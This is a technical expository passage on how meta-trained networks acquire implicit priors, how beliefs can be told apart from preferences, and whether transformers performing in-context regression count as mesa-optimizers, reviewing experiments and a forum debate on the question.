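This is the posterior predictive distribution. It averages the forecasts that would be right for each task, weighting each forecast by the task's probability given the data so far. Before any data arrive, the weights are the shares P(θ), so the training mix serves as the prior.

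The proof assumes that some setting of the weights reaches the minimum and that training finds it, which Ortega and colleagues call a very strong assumption. It also assumes that the task at hand belongs to the training family. For such a task, the extra log loss over a whole sequence, compared with a predictor that knew the task from the start, is at most −log P(θ), where P(θ) is the task's prior probability. This limit is about 10 bits for a task that made up a thousandth of training, however long the sequence, but there is no such limit for a task that was absent from training.

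When a network is trained on rewards instead of log loss, the optimum is an agent whose average reward over the training mix is as high as any agent could achieve, which is what "Bayes-optimal" means for an agent. In either case, the trained network need not compute its training objective, just as the running average does not compute a squared error.

A prior arises in the same way in spontaneous meta-learning, where nobody sets up a family of tasks. Ortega and colleagues consider a network with finitely many memory states that learns from one endless stream of data, whose source also has finitely many states. At least one memory state must then recur infinitely often. Cutting the stream each time that state recurs divides it into episodes that all start from the same memory, and the state of the source at each cut serves as the hidden task. Training on the stream therefore amounts to training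 on a family of tasks with a prior, though nobody chose either. The researchers regard this as an open safety problem because it is hard to control what such a network will learn.

### Comparing a network's memory with the ideal one

For a coin of unknown bias, the ideal predictor needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. If all biases are equally likely at the start, it predicts heads with probability (heads + 1) / (flips + 2). Heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads leave it in the same state. The theory predicts that a trained network's memory will work in much the same way.

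In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained networks with optimal solutions on 14 tasks for which they could compute those solutions. Ten tasks required predicting coin flips, three-way outcomes, or draws from exponential and Gaussian distributions, and the other four were two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps, and the hidden parameters changed between episodes. They trained ten recurrent networks on each task. The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from optimal. Networks from different training runs differed early in training but ended up close to the same solution.

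Mikulik and colleagues compared the internal workings using the idea of simulation from computer science. One machine simulates another if the second machine's states can be translated into the first's so that the translation still holds after each new input and the outputs match. For example, the memory of a network that has seen two heads and a tail should translate into the pair (2, 1). After another head, the new memory should translate into (3, 1), and the prediction made from that pair should match the network's own. The researchers trained a small auxiliary network to translate the network's memory into the ideal statistics, and then to translate in the opposite direction.

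The translation worked very well in the first direction, but in the second the outputs did not always match. Mikulik and colleagues think the networks retain more information than they need, which training does not penalize. For example, a network may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads, while the ideal predictor is in the same state after both, and no translation can map that one state to both of the network's.

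On the bandit tasks, a translator could often recover the ideal statistics from the memories of untrained networks about as well as from those of trained ones. A large random recurrent network tends to enter a different state for every history, so a good enough translator can recover the counts even though the network doesn't use them. Being able to read beliefs out of a network therefore doesn't show that the network uses them, and comparing outputs gives better evidence than comparing states.

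These results support the claim that the bandit networks track sufficient statistics much more than the claim that they have objectives. The optimal player in the comparison used Gittins indices that the researchers had computed in advance, so during a game it only had to update its counts and look up which arm to pull. Even if a network is equivalent to a Bayes-optimal agent in every state and output, then, that does not settle whether it represents what it is playing for.

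### Nine heads in ten flips

An implicit prior can also make a competent network fail in new conditions. Statisticians describe expectations about a coin with a Beta distribution. A learner that starts from Beta(a, b) predicts as if it had already seen a heads and b tails, so after h heads in n flips it gives heads a probability of

(a + h) / (a + b + n)

Suppose one network was trained on coins with biases drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, a Beta(1,1) distribution, and another on nearly fair coins, with biases drawn from Beta(50,50). Both then see 9 heads in 10 flips of a new coin. The first predicts heads with probability 10/12, or 0.83, and the second with probability 59/110, or 0.54. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the first network will typically reach a prediction of 0.8 after about 6 flips, and the second after about 300.

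Each network can now buy a ticket that costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if the coin lands heads. The first values the ticket at 83 cents and buys it. The second values it at 54 cents and doesn't buy it, forgoing an average gain of 30 cents a flip. Both networks value money in the same way and update their counts by the same rule. They differ only in their starting counts, though an observer might conclude that the second network dislikes gambling or dislikes heads.

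The second network misgeneralizes without having an unintended goal. Its training objective was correct, its learning procedure works as it should, and 0.54 would have been the right answer among nearly fair coins. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that in-context learning can be very efficient on familiar kinds of task but inherits the assumptions built into the training mix.

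As with the correlated arms, we can distinguish a bad prior from a bad goal by giving the network more evidence. After several hundred flips, the second network will buy the ticket if it can still count accurately over sequences that long. But no amount of evidence will correct a prior that gives the truth zero weight, and some goals make a network respond to evidence exactly as a prior would.

### Belief or preference

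Imagine an agent that faces two types of task. It should pull the left lever in type A and the right lever in type B, and it must infer the type from clues. Suppose first that its prior is 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, and that a correct pull is worth the same in both. Without clues, the left lever has an expected value of 0.8 and the right lever 0.2, so the agent pulls left. A clue three times as likely under B as under A raises the right lever's score to 0.6, still below the left lever's 0.8. A clue five times as likely under B raises it to 1.0, and the agent switches to the right lever.

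A second agent considers the two types equally likely but values success in type A four times as much. Its scores start at 2.0 for the left lever and 0.5 for the right. The first clue raises the right lever's score to 1.5 and the second raises it to 2.5, so this agent also switches after the second clue. The two agents will make the same choices whatever the clues, even though the first favors type A because it considers A more likely and the second because it values success in A more.

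The reason is that beliefs and stakes enter the decision only as a product. Having seen some data, an agent picks the action a with the highest value of

Σ_θ P(θ) P(data|θ) u(a, θ)

where u(a, θ) is the worth of action a in task θ. Multiply the prior weight of a task type by any positive factor, divide its stakes by the same factor, and the sum is unchanged. (If the new weights no longer add up to 1, rescaling them changes the score of every action in the same proportion.) A positive factor cannot reverse the order of the outcomes within a task type, so an agent that wants to lose in type A, and can see that it is in type A, gives itself away. But no series of choices can reveal how much of an agent's bias towards A is expectation and how much is concern, as long as the stakes stay tied to the task types.

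The ambiguity is already present in training. In the average loss above, P(θ) multiplies the loss on each task. Developers can show a network tasks of type A four times as often as tasks of type B, or show both equally often and multiply the loss on A by four. Both methods give the same objective, apart from an overall scale, and the same optimal network. There may be no answer to whether that network expects A or cares about A beyond a description of how it was trained.

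Some interventions would distinguish a biased expectation from a biased valuation. Suppose that type A has always paid in gold tokens and type B in silver. If an experimenter tells the agent that the tokens have been swapped, an agent that merely expects A will keep pulling left, while an agent that values gold four times as much will now pull right. Researchers could also ask the agent for forecasts, provided that the part of the network that makes them was trained without extra weight on either type. Finally, if researchers could overwrite the network's estimate of the task type with even odds, and it still favoured the left lever by four to one, the bias would have to lie in its valuation.

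### Training an attitude to risk

Swapping the payoffs is an old idea in economics, where Daniel Ellsberg described a choice between an urn with known contents and one with an unknown mixture of colours. *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues, 2022) applies the argument to marbles where green wins and red loses. A player who avoids the unknown urn might suspect that it contains more red. If so, the player should switch to the unknown urn once red wins and green loses. People in Ellsberg's cases keep avoiding it, so a single prior about the colours cannot explain their choices. They are averse to ambiguity, meaning unknown odds.

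A Bayes-optimal agent has no such aversion. It is also neutral about risk, since only its average payoff matters. Grau-Moya and colleagues changed both attitudes while keeping the usual set-up, in which a recurrent network trains on many sampled tasks with a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. To change the attitude to risk, they changed only the way the environment responded. It drew outcomes with probabilities in proportion to

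(true probability) × e^(βV)

where V is the agent's own current estimate of how good the outcome is. When β is negative, the environment works against the agent. Take an even gamble between winning 1 and losing 1. With β at −0.5, the chance of winning falls from 0.5 to about 0.27, so the gamble is worth about −0.46 and a certain payoff of zero looks better. For small β the agent's valuation is roughly the mean payoff plus β times the variance.

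They then let the trained agents choose between an urn that always paid zero and an urn of ten marbles that paid +1, 0 or −1 depending on the colour, without interfering in the draws. Agents trained with β at −1 mostly chose the safe urn, and agents trained with higher values took more risks. In one sense these agents acquired a new attitude to risk, which their designers could set with a single number. But each agent was trained to maximize its average reward in the world it experienced. An agent that avoids risk because it learned to value safety behaves like one that expects the draw to go against it, so this attitude could just as well be a belief.

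The experiment on ambiguity separates the parts more clearly. The researchers trained 20 agents on urns of red, white and green marbles, then fixed their weights. Another agent saw only the average and spread of their value estimates, and learned to act on urns that also contained blue marbles. In the tests, yellow marbles, which no agent had seen before, replaced the blue ones. The 20 agents disagreed more as the number of yellow marbles rose. If blue marbles had been penalized in training, the additional agent avoided urns with many yellow marbles, and if blue had been rewarded, it sought out such urns. Training could therefore reverse the system's attitude to the unknown without changing the 20 agents, but only because the designers had put that criterion in a separate network.

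### Testing whether a trained network has a prior

So far, the argument has mostly concerned networks that reach the optimum. Real networks may fall short, and then there may be no prior at all that accounts for their behaviour. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning a Posterior Sampler?*, using the Decision-Pretrained Transformer designed by Lee and co-authors. The transformer reads a record of pulls and payouts from a bandit and learns, through supervised training, to name the best arm. In theory, with enough capacity and unlimited data, it becomes a posterior sampler, picking each arm with the probability that the arm is best given the record, as Thompson sampling does explicitly.

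Any posterior sampler for these bandits must satisfy two conditions, whatever its prior. One is sufficient-statistic invariance, which means that the choice probabilities must be the same for any two records that agree on how often each arm was pulled and how much it paid in total. (For bandits whose arms share an unknown parameter, the statistic is slightly more complicated.) Chen and colleagues changed records without changing these totals, either by sorting the pulls from the lowest payout to the highest or by replacing each arm's payouts with their average plus noise that cancelled out.

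The other condition is the martingale property, which requires that a learner's predictions not drift on average when new data are drawn from those predictions. The coin learner that starts from Beta(1,1) has this property. After 9 heads in 10 flips, it gives heads a probability of 10/12. Another head would raise this to 11/13, and a tail would lower it to 10/13. Weighted by the learner's own probabilities, the average is (10/12)(11/13) + (2/12)(10/13) = 10/12. To test a network for this property, one generates the rest of a game many times from the network's own predictions and checks whether its choice probabilities drift on average.

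The original design predicts only actions and cannot generate payouts, so Chen and colleagues built two variants that predict both. Across three kinds of bandit, all three designs failed every test of sufficient-statistic invariance. One variant also failed every martingale test, and the other failed all but two. These failures barely showed in performance. On bandits with Gaussian payouts, the second variant's losses closely followed those of Thompson sampling.

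An obvious possible cause of the failures is the order of the record, since a transformer normally receives the position of each item. Chen and colleagues removed this information from two of the designs, so that the network treated the record as an unordered collection. Sorting the record could then make no difference, but the networks still failed when payouts were replaced, and the variant to which the martingale tests could be applied failed those too.

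The tests establish that the deviations are systematic, but not that they are large enough to count heavily against the theory. With 5,000 samples each, the tests can detect very small deviations, so a p-value below 10⁻³⁰⁰, which many of them produced, does not measure how far a network is from having a prior. Sorted records, in which all the losses come before the wins, are also extremely rare in training, so training does little to make a network accurate on them. The martingale tests are less open to this objection because the network generates the continuation itself, although small errors may accumulate over several hundred pulls. Mikulik and colleagues had already suspected that their networks were sensitive to order. They measured the distance from ideal behaviour and found it close to zero. Chen and colleagues tested whether it was exactly zero and found that it was not.

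Large language models have failed a similar test. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) examined models of that period, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama-2 and Mistral. According to Chen and colleagues' summary, the models' in-context learning violated the martingale property and so was not Bayesian.

The title of Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, seems to contradict all this. Under squared loss, they split the error of any in-context predictor into two parts, the posterior variance and the Bayes gap. The posterior variance is the uncertainty that remains even for an ideal Bayesian predictor, and only more examples in the context can reduce it. The Bayes gap is the average squared distance between the network's predictions and the ideal predictor's. For a simplified transformer that gives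 every example equal attention, they prove that the gap shrinks as the network grows and trains on more and longer prompts. They also show that when training mixes several types of task, the ideal predictor's uncertainty about the type falls exponentially with the number of examples. In their experiments with a more ordinary transformer, a formula combining the number and length of training prompts explained 91% of the variation in the gap, while neither quantity alone explained more than 3%.

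A small average gap is compatible with every failure that Chen and colleagues found, so "provably Bayesian" here means that training moves the network towards the Bayesian answer. The theorem also assumes that the order of the examples carries no information, that the tasks are bounded, and that test tasks come from the same mix as the training tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki allow the inputs to change and bound the resulting change in the gap by the size of the shift, but they do not allow the mix of tasks to change, which is when a wrong prior does harm. *Bayesian Optimality of In-Context Learning with Selective State Spaces* (Zhang and Xing, 2026) proves a comparable result for another type of network, assuming that training reaches a global optimum and that the prior covers every possible task.

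It seems reasonable to treat a network's implicit prior as an approximation that works well on familiar tasks and may fail on others. This also makes any goal inferred from the network's choices less reliable, since the usual methods assume coherent beliefs and then find preferences that, combined with those beliefs, would explain the choices. If no prior fits the choices exactly, the inferred preferences may partly reflect calculation errors.

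### Memorized tasks and general solutions

Even when a prior describes a network's behavior well, it may differ from the mix of tasks in training. Suppose developers pick 50 coins at random from all possible biases and train a network only on those 50. A network whose prior covers only those 50 biases would have the lowest training loss. But the network may learn to handle a coin of any bias, as if its prior covered the full range the developers picked from.

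The number of training tasks determines which of the two happens. In 2023 Raventós and co-authors found that transformers trained on few tasks memorize them, and that a general solution appears only above a threshold number of tasks. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports the same transition for urns of coloured balls and for linear regression. *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning* (2025) finds that the threshold persists when the training tasks share structure, and that it does not depend on the test tasks.

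The range of training tasks matters as well as their number. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025), the training tasks come from a limited region of a sphere of possible tasks. Networks trained on a small region fail outside it, but once the region reaches an angle of about 120 degrees, they do well over the whole sphere. A Bayesian learner whose prior was the training distribution could not do this, because no amount of evidence can raise a probability of zero. These networks behave as if their prior were broader than the training distribution, presumably because a transformer can represent a general rule more easily than a rule with a boundary.

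*What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) recovers a small transformer's prior by sampling from the network's own predictions, then compares it with two candidate priors. With eight training tasks, the recovered prior matched those eight. As the number of tasks grew, the network's apparent posterior moved from the memorized tasks towards the general solution. The two candidate priors are hard to tell apart when there are many tasks, so the difference shows up mainly in how the network responds to data. The method depends on self-generated continuations, as the martingale tests do, and may be less reliable for networks that fail those tests.

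The prior can also change during training. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) gives a theory of this change for documents drawn from a fixed number of topics. If there are enough topics, the network first learns a general way to adapt to each document it reads. With more training data, it moves to a specialized solution for the topics it was trained on. The more topics there are, the longer the general solution lasts. Two checkpoints from the same training run may therefore treat an unfamiliar document quite differently, even though the training objective did not change.

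## Transformers that fit a regression in context

An implicit prior describes what a network will predict from given data, but not how the network computes that prediction. For transformers trained on regression problems, researchers have worked out much of the computation, and it closely resembles gradient descent. The loss that this process reduces is an inner loss, and the cases are small enough for us to determine where it comes from and whether the network contains it.

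### One attention layer as one gradient step

Suppose a transformer reads the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and must then supply the number that goes with 3. One way to do this is to fit a line through the origin, y = wx, by gradient descent on half the summed squared error:

L(w) = ½(w·1 − 2)² + ½(w·2 − 4)²

The gradient of this loss is the sum of (wx − y)x over the pairs. At w = 0 it equals −(2·1 + 4·2) = −10. A step of size 0.1 moves w from 0 to 1, so the prediction for x = 3 is 3. The least-squares solution is w = 2, which predicts 6, so one step moves w halfway to the solution.

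An attention layer seems to do something quite different. From each item in the context, its frozen weights produce two lists of numbers, a key and a value, and from the item it is working on they produce a query. The layer multiplies the query by each key to get a score, multiplies each value by its score, and adds up the results. (Standard attention first passes the scores through a function called softmax, which turns them into positive shares that sum to 1. Linear attention leaves this out.) Let the keys be the inputs 1 and 2, the values the targets 2 and 4, and the query 3, and let the weights scale the result by 0.1. The layer's output is

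0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3

The two methods agree because they do the same multiplications in a different order. Gradient descent adds up the products of inputs and targets to get w, then multiplies w by the query. Attention multiplies each product by the query and then adds up the results, so it never computes w separately. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson et al., 2022) proves the equivalence for inputs and targets of any dimension. It averages the error over the pairs instead of summing it, which only rescales the step size.

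Further layers can take further steps. The first layer can also subtract the new line's prediction from each target, which leaves 2 − 1 = 1 for the first pair and 4 − 2 = 2 for the second. A second layer applied to these remainders adds 1.5 to the prediction, for a total of 4.5, and a third brings it to 5.25. In this example, each layer halves the remaining distance to 6.

The step size is part of the frozen weights, so a layer whose step suits inputs of one size will overshoot badly on larger ones. A step of 0.2 would have reached 6 at once. But if the pairs are (2, 4) and (4, 8), which lie on the same line, the same step takes w to 8 and the prediction for 3 to 24.

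### What training finds

Suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. To test this, von Oswald and his co-authors trained a single linear attention layer on regression problems, each with a new rule, ten example pairs and ten-dimensional inputs. They compared it with a layer they had built by hand to take one gradient step with the best step size. On 10,000 new problems, the two layers made almost the same predictions and responded in almost the same way to changes in the query. After correcting for scale, they averaged the two layers' weights. The resulting layer performed equally well, which would be surprising if the original two used different methods. The predictions of the trained layer and the gradient step also worsened together when inputs were larger than in training.

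The Alignment Forum post *no convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation* accepts this result but finds it less remarkable than it sounds, because a single gradient step on a linear model already has nearly the same form as a linear layer. This is fair because such a layer can only add up products of its inputs, and the training problems treated every input dimension alike, so there was little left to learn except the step size. When some input directions vary more than others, the best layer adjusts its step for each direction, which is called preconditioned gradient descent. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (Ahn, Cheng et al., 2023) analyses this case.

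Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent run for one step per layer. Von Oswald and his co-authors matched them with a variant they called GD++, which also transforms the inputs between steps. The forum post objects that GD++ has extra parameters, ten for a five-layer network, which were tuned to make it fit. Networks with softmax attention fitted the theory less well.

A second paper answers part of this objection. In the 2022 experiments, developers had deliberately given the network regression problems. In *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) trained networks only to predict the next item in a sequence, which is also how developers first train language models. In the simplest case, each item was a list of numbers made by applying a fixed random rotation to the previous item and adding noise. Every sequence had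 its own rotation, so the network could not memorize a single rotation and had to estimate it from the sequence so far. Other sequences hid part of the state or followed non-linear rules.

Fitting a rule to a sequence requires pairs of consecutive items, but a transformer receives each item separately. The theory therefore implies that an early layer should join each item to the one before it. The researchers tested this with probes, simple linear decoders trained to recover a given quantity from a network's internal activity. In the trained transformer, a probe could recover the previous item almost perfectly from the first layer's output at the current position. When part of the state was hidden, so that one item was not enough to predict the next, probes could recover several earlier items. The researchers call this joining of items token binding.

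Later layers then seem to do the fitting. In networks with only linear attention, a formula with 16 parameters could replace the 3,200 parameters of each attention head with almost no loss of accuracy. In standard transformers, probes predicted the next item more accurately at deeper layers and with longer contexts. Probes also recovered a transformed version of the input that speeds up gradient descent, and did so more easily at deeper layers. As the context grew, the prediction errors of three-layer and seven-layer networks fell almost exactly as they did for three and seven steps of the constructed algorithm. The researchers had tuned that algorithm to predict as well as possible, not to match the networks, so this agreement is stronger evidence than the agreement with GD++.

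The probe results are weaker evidence because any network that predicts well, whatever its method, must contain better information about the next item in later layers. In the bandit experiments, even untrained networks contained recoverable counts. The transformed input is more specific to the theory, but it would also appear in a network that solved the least-squares problem another way.

### Reusing the fit on a different task

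The 2023 paper reports a test of the frozen networks on ordinary regression examples, written as input, target, input, target, and so on. The networks had never trained on such a task, but their errors fell as they read more examples. They still did worse than they could have, because token binding joins every item to the next, including each target to the unrelated input that follows it.

Written out with the query, the earlier pairs become 1, 2, 2, 4, 3. A network that fits each number to the next one uses the pairs 1→2, 2→2, 2→4 and 4→3, although only the first and third are examples of the rule. Least squares on all four gives a slope of 1.04 and a prediction of about 3.1 instead of 6. Von Oswald and his co-authors also use these false pairs to explain why the first few examples can make a language model's performance worse before further ones improve it. Performance improved considerably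 when they inserted a separator after each pair and trained only the separator's representation.

Here the learning procedure works in new conditions as it did in training, but its inner loss no longer suits the task. The network still fits each item to its successor, which was the right thing to fit in every training sequence, just as red doors were the right doors in training. But this only makes its predictions worse, and the network does not act to obtain sequences that are easier to fit.

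### When the mechanism provably emerges

Experiments show that training found the mechanism in particular cases. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) proves that training must find it under certain conditions. The network is a single layer of linear attention that receives each item already joined to the previous one. Each sequence follows x(t+1) = Wx(t), where W is a random matrix, drawn anew for each sequence, that acts on each coordinate separately and leaves its size unchanged. Training uses gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and the weights start from a simple diagonal pattern. The proof also requires certain averages of products of the first item's coordinates to be zero, which is true of independent coordinates with zero mean and finite moments, such as Gaussian ones.

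Training then always converges to a layer that takes one gradient step from zero on the least-squares problem. If the first item is instead a fixed list of ones, the proof fails, and the trained layer does not perform plain gradient descent. In simulations, it appeared to perform a preconditioned version. In other simulations that started from ordinary random weights, training still produced a diagonal structure, with a different step size for each dimension.

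Even where the mechanism emerges, it can predict badly. When the first item is Gaussian and sequences are long, the layer's predictions average one fifth of the true values. A coordinate keeps its starting size x throughout a sequence, and with a long context the layer's prediction for it is the correct next value times sx², where s is the step size. The error is then x(1 − sx²). Its average square is smallest when s is the average of x⁴ divided by the average of x⁶. For Gaussian coordinates with variance σ² this is 3σ⁴/(15σ⁶), or 1/(5σ²), and since x² averages σ², the factor sx² averages 1/5. Coordinates that start large contribute most of the error, so training produces a step size that suits them but is far too small for the rest.

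The step reduces the inner loss, but the training loss determined its length. A frozen network that descends an inner loss may stop far from the minimum, because it goes only as far as was useful on average in training.

### Where the inner loss comes from

The inner loss and the training loss are both squared errors in these experiments, but the best possible predictor for such tasks shows that the match is partly a coincidence.

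Suppose that in every training task the slope w is drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance τ², and that each target is wx plus Gaussian noise with variance σ². By Bayes' rule, the log probability of a slope given the data is, up to a constant,

−Σ(y − wx)² / 2σ² − w² / 2τ²

Multiplying by −2σ² turns the most probable slope into the one that minimizes

Σ(y − wx)² + (σ²/τ²) w²

Statisticians call this ridge regression. It adds a penalty on large slopes to the squared error. The strength of the penalty, λ, is the noise variance divided by the prior variance. Because the prior and the noise are both Gaussian, the most probable slope is also the average one, so predicting with it gives the mean of the posterior predictive distribution, which is the best prediction under squared error. The 2023 paper likewise describes its networks' algorithm as finding the most probable model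 under the correct prior.

For the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the minimum is at w = 10/(5 + λ). With no noise, the prediction for 3 is 6. If the noise and the slopes have equal variance, λ is 1 and the prediction is 5. If the noise variance is five times the slope variance, the prediction is 3, the same as after a single gradient step on the unpenalized error. A network that predicts 3 could therefore be taking that one step or fully minimizing the penalized error. Adding a third pair, (3, 6), would distinguish the two methods, since the gradient step would then predict 8.4 and the ridge solution about 4.4.

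The penalty on slopes comes from the training tasks, not the training loss. The square in the first term also comes from the tasks, because their noise is Gaussian. If developers had trained the network on absolute error, the best prediction would be the median of the posterior predictive distribution. The median and mean of a Gaussian are the same, so the ideal network would still use ridge regression. If the training loss were squared error but the noise included occasional large errors, the ideal network would learn to discount outliers. Someone who knew the training loss would therefore also need to know the data to work out the inner loss.

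An inner loss that suited the training data can therefore be wrong for other data. Suppose a network is given five examples with the same input and the targets 2, 2, 2, 2 and 12. The mean, 4, minimizes squared error, and the median, 2, minimizes absolute error. If the 12 is a typing error, 2 is the better prediction. A network trained on tasks with Gaussian noise and little penalty will still predict about 4, even if its calculations are accurate.

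The problem of telling belief from preference comes up again here. The network's predictions fit both a belief that the noise is Gaussian and a stronger aversion to large errors than to small ones. The first description seems more natural, because the squared term came from the noise in the training data.

### Is this mesa-optimization?

Von Oswald and colleagues wrote in 2022 that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers". A LessWrong post about their work, *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent*, started an argument about this claim. The commenter davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Another participant replied that most of the worry about optimizers depends on what they optimize, and added that arguments about power-seeking do not apply if the function does not score outcomes in the world, and that most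 functions are perfectly safe to optimize.

Davidad agreed that these networks are not consequentialist, meaning that they do not choose outputs for their effects in the world. They improve the fit of an internal model to the data in context. Davidad still thought the result removed one reason to doubt that dangerous mesa-optimizers could arise, namely that an internal optimization algorithm might be too inefficient or awkward for training to find. One could still argue that training favours networks that optimize fit over networks that optimize outcomes.

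A defender of the label pointed out that the 2019 definition includes no condition about power or consequences. Gradient descent is an optimization algorithm, and squared error is an objective. If only power-seeking agents counted as optimizers, the process that trains neural networks would not count either.

The commenter nostalgebraist replied that the definition does require an objective represented within the system, and that the trained layer lacks one. The layer computes a fixed function that happens to be the derivative of another function, rather than taking a function and working out its derivative. It cannot take gradients in general, and nobody could redirect it to absolute error, because the squared error is hard-coded. Calling such a program an optimizer is "vacuous", nostalgebraist argued, because any program's behavior maximizes some function.

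The mathematics of the single layer supports this objection more strongly than the discussion showed. *MesaNet* (von Oswald, Scherrer and colleagues, 2025) derives linear attention from a different loss, which for single numbers is −ywx for each pair. For (1, 2) and (2, 4), the total is −10w. Its gradient is −10 everywhere, so a step from zero with learning rate 0.1 gives w = 1 and a prediction of 3, as before. Squared error is lowest at w = 2, but −10w keeps falling as w grows. The same computation is therefore a step towards the best fit under squared error and towards an infinite slope under the other loss, and nothing in a single layer determines which of these is its objective.

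Several layers can distinguish the two losses. A second step on the squared error adds 0.5 to w, because the first step has reduced the targets to the residuals, while a second step on the other loss adds another 1. The deep networks of 2023 behave like repeated steps on squared error. That description has some content when applied to them, because it predicts how they respond to longer contexts and would be false of a network that only added up products.

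Nostalgebraist's remedy was to require that an optimizer be retargetable, meaning that it can take a new objective without other changes. The defender found this reasonable but asked what would count. Would it be enough if a prompt could switch a circuit between three losses, or if no prompt could but changing one parameter inside the network would? And how much of a circuit can someone change before it is a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target? The defender suspected that there might be no sharp cutoff, as with other terms in the field such as "agent".

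Switching the regression circuit from squared error to absolute error would change only the values, not the keys, queries or final sum. For any loss that depends only on the remainders y − wx, the gradient step adds up f(y − wx)·x over the pairs. For squared error, f leaves the remainder unchanged, and for absolute error, f replaces it with +1 or −1 according to its sign. With absolute error, the first step on the two pairs would take w to 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 0.3 and the prediction to 0.9.

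An engineer could thus retarget the circuit by inserting a small component that computes signs, which linear attention cannot do alone. But this component would not replace anything in the trained network. Because f does nothing for squared error, no part of the network represents the criterion. The network does have a place where a different criterion could be inserted, which a bottle cap lacks, but the 2019 definition requires more than that. On a strict reading, then, the layer does not meet the definition, and neither does the running average.

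Changing the targets in the context also changes what the circuit fits, and it fits arbitrary targets as readily as ones that follow a true rule. But its standard for a good fit stays fixed. If language models infer from the prompt which standard applies, as nostalgebraist noted, this mechanism cannot explain how.

### Doubts about real language models

Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesized that language models learn in context through similar mechanisms, but warned that their results probably explain only a limited part of the process. The sceptical forum post gives a reason to expect them to explain less, and its argument is similar to Demski's about task location. A language model asked for the capital of Germany, after a few similar questions with answers, already has the answer stored in its weights, and it is unclear what regression problem would have "Berlin" as its solution.

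Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, point out that much of the evidence for this hypothesis comes from networks trained on the same family of problems used to test them, whereas language models train on natural text. They calculate that the hand-made construction, scaled up to the language model LLaMA, would require more than 99.99% of the key and query weights to be zero. Far fewer of LLaMA's actual weights are. In another model, GPT-J, the ability to learn from examples stayed about the same over a stretch of training in which the weights kept changing.

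These observations about weights are limited evidence. Von Oswald and his co-authors had noted that only certain products of the weight matrices have to match their construction, and a network can store the same quantities in different coordinates, where few weights would be zero. Many settings of the weights could therefore implement the same step, and a network could move between them while still implementing it.

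A stronger argument is that the order of examples affects in-context learning, whereas a gradient step on a whole batch gives the same result in any order. Shen et al. gave LLaMA-7B eight examples from a news classification task in ten different orders, and its output probabilities varied with the order. They also found that in-context learning and fine-tuning on the same examples changed the model's outputs differently. These results count against the claim that in-context learning is gradient descent for every language model and every task. They do not rule out a circuit that fits regressions when a prompt contains numbers. Shen et al. conclude that the equivalence "remains an open hypothesis".

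Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025) later proved a different equivalence for large models in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*. In designs such as Gemma and Llama, a context has the same effect on the next token as a certain change to the weights. The researchers asked Google's Gemma 3 for a Martian weather forecast in the voice of a slightly annoyed robot, then removed the prompt and altered the weights instead. Apart from small numerical errors, the altered model produced the same text.

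The theorem holds for any context, whether or not it contains anything to learn from, so it doesn't prove that prompts train language models. Computing the change in weights required first running the model with the prompt, and every token needed a new change. Infinitely many other changes would have had the same effect. The proof doesn't require the change to reduce an error. It shows that one can describe a prompt as a weight update, but it doesn't show that the model contains a loss.

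Recent overviews still present gradient descent as one of several accounts of in-context learning. *When Context Sticks* (2026), for example, lists it alongside implicit Bayesian inference, induction heads and function vectors. An induction head finds earlier places in the text that resemble the current one and copies what followed them. A function vector is a compact representation of a task that a few attention heads pass to the rest of the model. The accounts overlap, since an induction head also begins by joining each token to its predecessor. But in the 2023 experiments, matching by similarity did worse than least squares as the number of dimensions grew, so gradient descent and induction heads are competing explanations for those tasks. The evidence for a gradient-based inner loss is good for small transformers on regression problems but weak for language models processing language.

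### Layers built to minimize a loss

Some researchers, unsure of finding an inner loss in trained transformers, have built one into the architecture. In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues designed the mesa-layer, a single layer that computes a least-squares solution directly. If trained transformers approach that solution over many layers, a layer that computes it directly should do better. On their synthetic tasks, a two-layer network containing a mesa-layer outperformed standard seven-layer transformers.

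MesaNet, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, brings the idea to language. At each position in a text, the layer looks for the matrix Φ that minimizes

½ Σ ‖v − Φk‖² + a penalty on the size of Φ

where k and v are the keys and values of the text so far and older items count for less. It then applies Φ to the current query. With 1 and 2 as keys, 2 and 4 as values, 3 as the query and no penalty or forgetting, the layer returns 6, where linear attention with a step of 0.1 returned 3. The layer finds the solution with a standard numerical method, usually in 30 steps. When the researchers let it stop as soon as the error was small enough, it needed about 9 steps on average and predicted text equally well.

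Von Oswald and colleagues trained MesaNets with up to a billion parameters on 50 billion tokens of text. The largest predicted text about as well on average as a transformer of the same size and better than earlier networks with a fixed-size memory. On tasks that require recalling details from the context it scored 41.8, ahead of those networks but well behind the transformer's 52.3.

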